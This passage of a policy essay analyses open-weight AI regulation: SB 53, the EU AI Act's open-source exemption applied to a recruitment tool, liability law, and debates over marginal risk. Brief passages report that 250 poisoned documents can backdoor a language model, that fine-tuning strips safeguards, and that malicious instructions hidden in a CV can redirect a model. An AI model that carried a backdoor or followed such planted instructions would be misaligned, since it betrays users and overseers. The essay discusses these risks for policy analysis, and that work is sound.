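California's SB 53 also requires a transparency report when a frontier developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The law sets no compute threshold for a substantial modification, so a change that uses little compute could require a new report if its effect is significant enough, for example if the developer releases a version without its usual safeguards.

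*More on SB 53*, an essay written before the bill became law, objected that the bill did not specify whose modifications to a model would create duties for the original developer. If a stranger altered an open model, the developer might have to report on a version it knew nothing about, made by someone it could not identify. The essay proposed adding a sentence stating that changes by unaffiliated third parties create no new duties for the original developer.

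The duty to report arises when a frontier developer *deploys* a modified version of a model. If someone else alters a developer's model and uploads it, the developer has not deployed the altered version, so on the most natural reading it owes no report. No court appears to have ruled on this.

The modifier probably does not have to file a report either. According to the essay, SB 53 covers a developer only if that person has used, or intends to use, the necessary compute, so a large company could avoid the law by customising someone else's frontier model. A reader commented that the law counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. If that included another company's run, anyone who briefly fine-tuned a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would become a frontier developer. The essay's reading is more plausible, because the definition refers to compute that the person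 has used. The dispute has no practical effect on open models as long as they all stay below the threshold.

### A recruitment tool built on an exempt model

Critics argue that open-source exemptions push risk onto the companies that build products. A good test of this claim is a small recruitment software company that downloads an exempt model, builds a tool that scores job applications, and sells it to employers under its own name.

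The company is the provider of an AI system that is probably high-risk. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 classify a tool that ranks and filters candidates as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions, but not a tool that only checks job adverts for discriminatory wording. The duties for high-risk recruitment systems apply from 2 December 2027.

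Before selling the tool, the company must write technical documentation, assess whether the tool complies with the Act and register it in an EU database. Small companies may use a simplified form for the documentation. The table lists the main things the company must document and where it can find the information.

| What the company must document | Where it can find the information |
|---|---|
| The tool's purpose, design and instructions for employers | Its own records |
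| Which model it uses and how it integrated or changed it | Its own records and the developer's published instructions |
| The origin and characteristics of the training data | Its own records for any data it added, but only public information for the original training |
| Accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination | Its own tests |
| Risks to applicants and measures against them | Its own analysis and tests |
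| Human oversight, record-keeping and monitoring after sale | Its own design |

Because the model is exempt, its developer does not have to give the company the document for integrators. The company still gets the usage information and the training summary, so it mainly loses detail about where the training data came from and how the developer selected it.

A company that builds on an open model without receiving the document for integrators loses less than critics might expect, because that document does not have to include bias test results. Those results belong in the technical documentation for the AI Office, so even a closed model's customer may never see them.

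Having the weights lets the company fill in some of the missing information. It can run thousands of applications through the model twice, changing only the applicant's name, and check whether women or people with foreign names get lower scores. The Digital Omnibus makes such tests easier because it allows companies to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider also can't change the company's copy of the model, so the company never has to repeat its tests for that reason.

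A company that integrates a model cannot tell from the weights which documents the developer trained on, or why the model ranks one applicant above another. Chae and colleagues describe a related problem they call "hidden heritage". Developers often train models on other models' outputs without disclosing it, so an integrator cannot tell where a model's refusals or attitudes come from.

Suppose the company also fine-tunes the model on 20,000 past hiring decisions of 1,000 tokens each. For the model with 37 billion active parameters, this takes about 4.4 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/250,000 of the one-third threshold. If managers used to favour men, the model may learn to do the same. The company is not the provider of the modified model, but it still has to test for this bias and document it because it is the provider of a high-risk system. The gap in the one-third rule therefore matters little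 here, though it matters more when nobody sells the modified model as part of a high-risk product.

The exemption only partly pushes risk downstream. The recruitment company would have the same duties if it used a closed model, but the exemption takes away some of the help it would otherwise get in meeting them. A legal right to information also doesn't guarantee that a company gets it. Endal and colleagues describe a company that built chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4 and struggled to get the required documentation from OpenAI. This is a single case, reported by people who advise such companies, but it suggests that integrators lack information about closed models too.

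### What integrators find on model pages

Integrators who download an open-weight model from Hugging Face may find no safety information on its page. Chae and colleagues examined the site's 500 most-downloaded open-weight models as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 425 named a licence, but only 376 had any safety-related content and only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

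Only 183 of the 500 cards contained terms related to harmful bias, the risk that matters most to the recruitment company. Even this number is generous, because the researchers counted any card that mentioned a keyword once. Many safety sections only warned that the model might produce harmful content, without describing any tests.

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4.2 million model, dataset and application cards for explicit references to the AI Act. The cards came from repositories created up to 2 September 2026. Two people independently classified the 2,000 cards that matched the search terms. Removing false matches and cards in other languages left 1,394, or 0.033% of the total.

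Of these, 1,012 were model cards, and 94% contained statements about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners claimed that their model complied. Others shifted responsibility to users, for example by stating that users in the EU were subject to the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues did not count how many owners shifted responsibility to users. They conclude that the statements focus on who is responsible rather than on how anyone complies.

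The tiny share of cards that mention the Act doesn't show that violations are widespread, because most repositories probably belong to people with no duties as model providers, and a card can contain everything the Act requires without naming it. Some owners also misunderstand the rules. One claimed that the Act itself excludes models below 10^23 FLOP, but that figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

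Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers rely on the open-source exemption without meeting its conditions. They cite a study in which only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a machine-readable licence. Without a licence, an integrator cannot assume it may use the model, let alone that the model is exempt. In another study they cite, researchers scored 100 model cards against the Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems. The cards usually included technical details but lacked much of the required information on safety and how to interpret the model's behaviour.

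Integrators get too little information, but neither study shows that the exemption is the cause. Neither compared exempt models with similar models that do not qualify, and Chae and colleagues took their sample before the Commission could impose fines. They also found that documentation depends mostly on who developed the model, with Meta and Google writing more about safety than Alibaba's Qwen team. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify for the exemption, while most Qwen models have a standard open-source licence. This pattern is consistent with the critics' claim, but Meta may write more about safety for reasons unrelated to European law.

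### Liability for harm

The AI Act's exemption does not affect liability, which comes from other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a company withholds relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective.

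The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. For example, a university might publish a medical language model as a research project, and a start-up might use it in an app that recommends the wrong dose of a drug. Under the directive, an injured patient could claim compensation from the start-up but not from the university.

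A commercial laboratory has less protection, because giving a model away can be part of its business. The laboratory could then be liable for a defective component alongside the company that sold the product, even if its model is exempt under the AI Act.

Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer and can also be liable as one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* assigns this liability to "deployers of modified models", which is too broad, because someone who merely uses a modified model is not its manufacturer.

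Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also become a new manufacturer under the directive, and vice versa. This would be simpler for companies, but using the one-third rule for both would be a mistake. A company could fine-tune a medical model for $250, make it dangerous and avoid liability as a manufacturer because it had used too little compute. Hacker and Holweg's test avoids this problem by considering risk. The Commission also says in its guidelines that they do not apply to other EU laws, "including on liability", so courts do not have to adopt its threshold.

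The directive would do little to help someone the recruitment tool wrongly rejects. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and certain damage to property and data, but not lost income or discrimination on their own. The applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as anti-discrimination law, and would usually claim against the employer.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, also places the main burden on whoever sells the product. It generally does not cover open-source software that the developer does not monetise. A manufacturer that uses such software in its product must check that the component does not compromise the product's security, tell the component's maintainers about any vulnerability it finds, and fix the problem in its product. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities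 since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

Software foundations and other organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards". They must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities, but the Act exempts them from fines.

The Cyber Resilience Act would apply to the recruitment tool if employers install it on their own computers, but probably not if they only use it through a website. If the Act applies, the company has to deal with security flaws throughout the support period, normally at least five years, even if the model's developer no longer supports the model. Having the weights helps because the company can retrain the model itself. But some weaknesses, such as following malicious instructions hidden in a CV, are hard to remove by training,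 so the company may have to add filters or limit what the tool can do.

The two laws shift risk to integrators more clearly than the AI Act's exemption does. As in Vietnam, a company that downloads a free model usually has to accept a licence that disclaims the developer's liability. But the company cannot disclaim its own liability to an injured customer, because the Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from excluding it by contract. Small customers of closed models may be little better off, since they usually have to accept the developer's standard terms.

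## Whether open models should be exempt

The AI Act exempts developers of less capable open-source models from some documentation requirements but gives developers of open frontier models no exemptions. Whether the exemptions should be broader or narrower depends on the duty and on how capable the model is. For example, an argument for exempting a university from documentation may not justify letting a large laboratory skip safety tests.

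### Four reasons for an exemption

The case for exempting open models rests on four claims:

1. Open models spread research and competition.
2. Published weights already provide the transparency that lawmakers want from the duties.
3. Compliance costs fall hardest on developers who earn nothing from releasing a model.
4. An open release adds little risk to what closed models and other sources already allow.

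If all four are true, duties on open developers cost society something and bring it little in return.

The claim about research and competition has the best support. Some research into how models work internally requires the weights, which an API does not provide. Competition is easiest to see in hosting, where any company with servers can offer an open model, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. The paper also reports that Chinese laboratories accounted for more than 45% of weekly traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter by April 2026. Open models matter even more in countries where nobody can train their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count that found public cloud regions with the chips AI needs in only 30 countries. The economic value of open models is less certain. Özcan and colleagues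 found few studies of it and had to infer it from related fields such as open-source software.

An exemption adds to the benefits of open release only if it leads some developers to publish weights they would otherwise keep private. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a licence that forfeits the EU exemption, and Meta did the same with Llama for years. Small teams may plausibly be more easily put off than Moonshot or Meta, but nobody appears to have measured how many models were released openly because of an exemption.

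An exemption that depends on the licence also favours some countries' developers over others. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese open releases above 20 billion parameters have an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. For large models without systemic risk, the EU exemption therefore probably helps Chinese developers more than American ones.

The transparency claim is weaker, because weights reveal little about the training data. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and AISI in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant a hidden "backdoor" in a language model. Someone who downloads the weights may never find the trigger that activates it. A defender of the exemption could answer that a developer who had planted a backdoor would be unlikely to mention it in the technical documentation, and that closed models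 are even harder to inspect. Both points are fair, and documentation is a poor defence against sabotage, but it can still reveal an honest developer's mistakes, such as a careless choice of data.

The most prominent complaint about costs comes from the White House adviser David Sacks. He accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which Fortune (2026) describes as using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Fixed compliance costs are harder for small teams to afford, but openness is a poor indicator of a developer's resources, since Meta and Alibaba publish weights and some closed start-ups have hardly any revenue. A threshold based on size or revenue would target the problem better.

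A better version of the argument is that an open developer creates value for people who never pay it, so the state should at least not add to its costs. This justifies some kind of subsidy, and exempting the developer from paperwork is a cheap one, but it does not justify waiving a safety test, because the people who benefit without paying also bear the harm if the model is dangerous.

### Whether an exemption makes developers more open

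*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to examine when regulation changes what a developer releases. The game has two players: a "generalist" that has already trained a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" that can fine-tune it for a particular field. Before they act, a regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source and what a developer must pay if its model falls short. This payment represents the cost of complying with the duties that open-source models are exempt from, so it also equals the value of the exemption.

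The players then take three steps:

1. They bargain over how to divide the revenue from the finished model.
2. The generalist chooses a level of openness between 0, which means no release, and 1, which means publishing everything without restrictions.
3. The specialist decides how much to improve the model.

Qiu and colleagues assume that a more open model is cheaper to fine-tune but that the specialist has to pay more of the cost of running it. The generalist loses revenue by opening the model and has to spend money on documentation and safety. In return, it gains reputation and saves on hosting. It opens the model to the required level only if the payment it would otherwise owe is at least:

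p = θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

Here θ is the required openness, α₀ is the model's original performance, and α₁ is its performance after fine-tuning. δ is the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is its gain in reputation from openness, and c is the cost of hosting.

Suppose the required openness is 0.5, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.01. If fine-tuning raises performance from 1 to 1.2, the generalist needs a payment of about 0.73 to open its model. If it raises performance from 5 to 5.2, the payment needed is about 3.5. The units are arbitrary, but the developer of the better model needs a much larger incentive because it gives up more revenue. A stricter definition of open source also requires a larger incentive.

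The main result is that the best policy depends on how good the original model is. For a weak model, some combinations of threshold and payment leave both players better off than no regulation, because the specialist improves the model enough to increase the revenue they share. For a strong model, regulation can at most shift income from the generalist to the specialist. If the payment is too small relative to the threshold, the generalist keeps its model closed and pays instead. If the threshold and payment are both very high, the generalist may not release the model at all.

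Qiu and colleagues assume that opening a better model costs more, which they justify partly by the need to manage safety risks. This cost accounts for about two thirds of the payment in the example above. Uploading a better model costs little extra, so a developer that neglects safety might need a much smaller incentive. Even without the assumed cost of opening a model, the required payment rises from about 0.23 for the weaker model to 1.0 for the stronger one.

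Applied to the EU, the model suggests that the exemption has little influence on the leading laboratories. It saves them the cost of at most three duties, which is small compared with the revenue they can earn from a strong AI model. It mostly rewards developers who would have been open anyway. This conclusion is only qualitative, because Qiu and colleagues did not put real costs into the equation. They also left out competition between several generalists and assumed that more openness is generally good. Their model therefore cannot show whether a dangerous AI model should be open, which depends on the risk its release would add.

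### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that an open release adds beyond what closed models, earlier open models and other sources already allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents it as one way to assess open models. A model that explains how to pick a simple lock adds almost no risk, because anyone can find a video that does the same.

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is still the best evidence that marginal risk can be small. After training the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, Wallace and colleagues found that it scored only about three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 on a set of outside tests. They concluded that gpt-oss added minimal risk beyond that of existing open models.

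The comparison with closed models favoured release by understating how much an attacker would gain from an equally capable open model. It used a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker could get out of o3 by tricking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless questions. But a real attacker using o3 has to get past its refusals and may lose their account.

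A small marginal risk can also coexist with a large total risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that on one of the biology tests in the gpt-oss study, the best open and closed models were within five percentage points of the estimated score for human experts. One more model at that level adds little risk only because other models already perform as well.

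The case for exempting open models weakens as they approach the frontier. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a certain kind of software flaw. If the first open model with this ability arrives two years later, software companies have had time to use the closed model to find and fix many of the flaws. If it arrives after four months, roughly the present lag on general ability, many users will not have installed the fixes. If an open model is the first to have the ability, its release gives everyone the ability before any defender has seen it.

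*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, bases its requirements on how a model compares with the frontier. Models well below the frontier need only simplified evaluation, models level with it need standardised tests, and models beyond it need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. The framework also considers how well a society can absorb the harm, so the same model might be acceptable in a country that patches its hospitals' computers quickly and too risky in one that does not. This is sensible in theory but hard to apply to open-weight models, because people in both countries can download them.

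The claim that the open models of late 2026 add little risk is unproven. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that no earlier open model in the British and American comparison had completed, so its release added some risk. How much is hard to tell, because few evaluations systematically compare a model with the alternatives an attacker already has. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also treats the added risk of open models as an unresolved question. Lawmakers can reasonably presume that a model far behind the frontier adds little risk, but they should ask for evidence before presuming the same of the strongest open models.

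### The case for equal duties

The opposing argument concerns only the most capable models:

1. A developer cannot take back published weights.
2. Safeguards built into the weights do not last, because users can remove them.
3. If a dangerous model becomes public, the developer therefore cannot correct the mistake.
4. The most capable open models need at least the same safety duties before release as closed ones.

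Hardly anyone disputes that release is irreversible. There is also strong evidence that safeguards on open models can be removed, although filtering the training data can help in some fields. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described the available techniques for safeguarding open models as immature.

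Critics have three main replies. One is that closed models are not safe either. People trick them into answering requests they should refuse, and some developers let customers fine-tune them, which can also weaken their safeguards. This is a good reason to test closed models thoroughly, but it does little to justify testing open ones less, because the developer of a closed model can still withdraw the fine-tuning service when something goes wrong.

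Another reply is that restrictions push people towards unsupervised tools. As evidence, *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. But this shows only that employees ignore bans on using such tools, and a duty to test a model before release does not ban anyone from using it afterwards.

The strongest reply is that defenders need open models, as Hugging Face did in July 2026 when closed models blocked its analysis of an intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) points out that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". The company ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the attack logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack.

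The incident is good evidence against banning open models but much weaker evidence against testing them, because a tested GLM-5.2 would have been just as useful. Hugging Face itself writes that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Developers of closed models could also solve part of the problem by placing fewer restrictions on trusted defenders. Uren mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI already run such programmes for leading security firms and researchers. However, a small company may not be in one of these programmes when it discovers an intrusion, and it could use an open model without joining one.

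Z.ai has since shown that an open developer can test a model before publishing its weights. It let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and released the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai also helped write a framework under which open models may need lower danger thresholds than closed ones. If a closed developer can use monitoring to control a dangerous ability and an open developer cannot, the same duty to reduce risk will sometimes allow the closed release but not the open one.

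The main disagreement about equal duties is whether to accept that a duty to test can ban some open models in practice. If no safeguard for a certain ability survives fine-tuning, no open model with that ability can pass the test. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never be safe enough to open. The Singapore Consensus raises the opposite concern, that keeping some models closed could hinder science or concentrate a great deal of power. Someone who thinks an AI-assisted pandemic is a realistic danger will accept much more concentration of power to prevent it than someone who thinks the danger is remote.

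### The industry letter and Amodei's answer

On 24 July 2026, while American officials were considering action against Chinese models, 25 companies and organisations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

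The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but write that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights". They also claim that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe", because closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask policymakers to fund computing power and shared training resources and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They do not ask for an exemption from safety testing, and they list rigorous evaluation among the advantages of openness.

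Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported, but Anthropic did not. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a position against open-model advocates.

In a statement on the website of his company, Anthropic, Amodei wrote that "open-weights models that don’t have dangerous capabilities are a public good" and that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He would exempt less capable models, such as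 those from start-ups and universities.

He agrees with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. But he does not accept that wide access must favour defenders over attackers, and considers the reverse "at least as likely". For example, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccinating the public would take years even in the best case. He writes that whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

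Both sides have money at stake. Closed laboratories benefit if regulators place heavier burdens on open competitors, and Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not show that either side is wrong.

The two texts are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Both the signatories and Amodei oppose prohibition. Amodei would exempt weak models, open or closed, from testing, which answers much of Sacks's complaint about start-ups. The signatories do not say what should happen when a strong model fails its tests. Amodei has the better argument about the attackers' advantage in biology, since nobody can patch a human body the way a company patches a server. In cybersecurity, the Hugging Face case is a concrete example in the signatories' favour.

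### Positions in between

One compromise is to base duties on capability and let developers publish a model as openly as its test results justify. Özcan and colleagues propose that most models stay freely available, while credentialed researchers get access to riskier ones, much as they do to sensitive medical data. Some would work with the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that prevents them from copying the weights. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai similarly uses green, yellow and red zones, which lead to full release, restricted or staged release, and no release for now.

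Tiers fit the evidence on marginal risk better than a general exemption does, but they need agreed tests and limits, which do not exist yet. A restricted download also becomes public if any recipient leaks the weights, so a sandbox is safer for models that could do serious harm.

A second compromise would reserve the exemption for fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Singapore's framework for generative AI sets a similar standard for calling a model open source, according to Qiu and colleagues. This would make the transparency claim much more convincing, because outsiders could check how the developer trained the model. But few developers would qualify, and Brookings argues that closed, open-weight and fully open models each play a distinct and useful role. Full openness also doesn't make a dangerous model safer, and published training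 code may help an attacker modify it. The exemption therefore makes sense for documentation duties but not for safety tests.

The Manhattan Institute proposed a third compromise in October 2026, which would give closed laboratories an incentive to become more open. American laboratories want Congress to give them an antitrust "safe harbour", which would protect them legally when they cooperate against threats such as the theft or distillation of their models. Competitors normally have to be careful about such cooperation because it can turn into collusion. Under the proposal, a laboratory that uses the safe harbour would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations.

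American developers release open models voluntarily and irregularly, so a company that builds on one cannot count on a successor. The schedule is meant to solve this problem. The reward may also be large enough to persuade developers to take part. In the economic model, the developer of a strong model opens it only for a large benefit, and legal permission to work with competitors is probably worth more to a leading laboratory than relief from some documentation.

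The Manhattan Institute admits that the models would have to be "strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish" and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. It believes such models exist, but only within a narrow range. That range could shrink, because every improvement in Chinese models raises the standard for an American release while the safety limit stays the same. A fixed schedule also puts pressure on the evaluators, who would have to tell a laboratory and its waiting customers if that year's model could not be released. The trade would be safer if a laboratory could meet its commitment with a weaker model whenever the planned one failed, even one that did not beat Chinese models.
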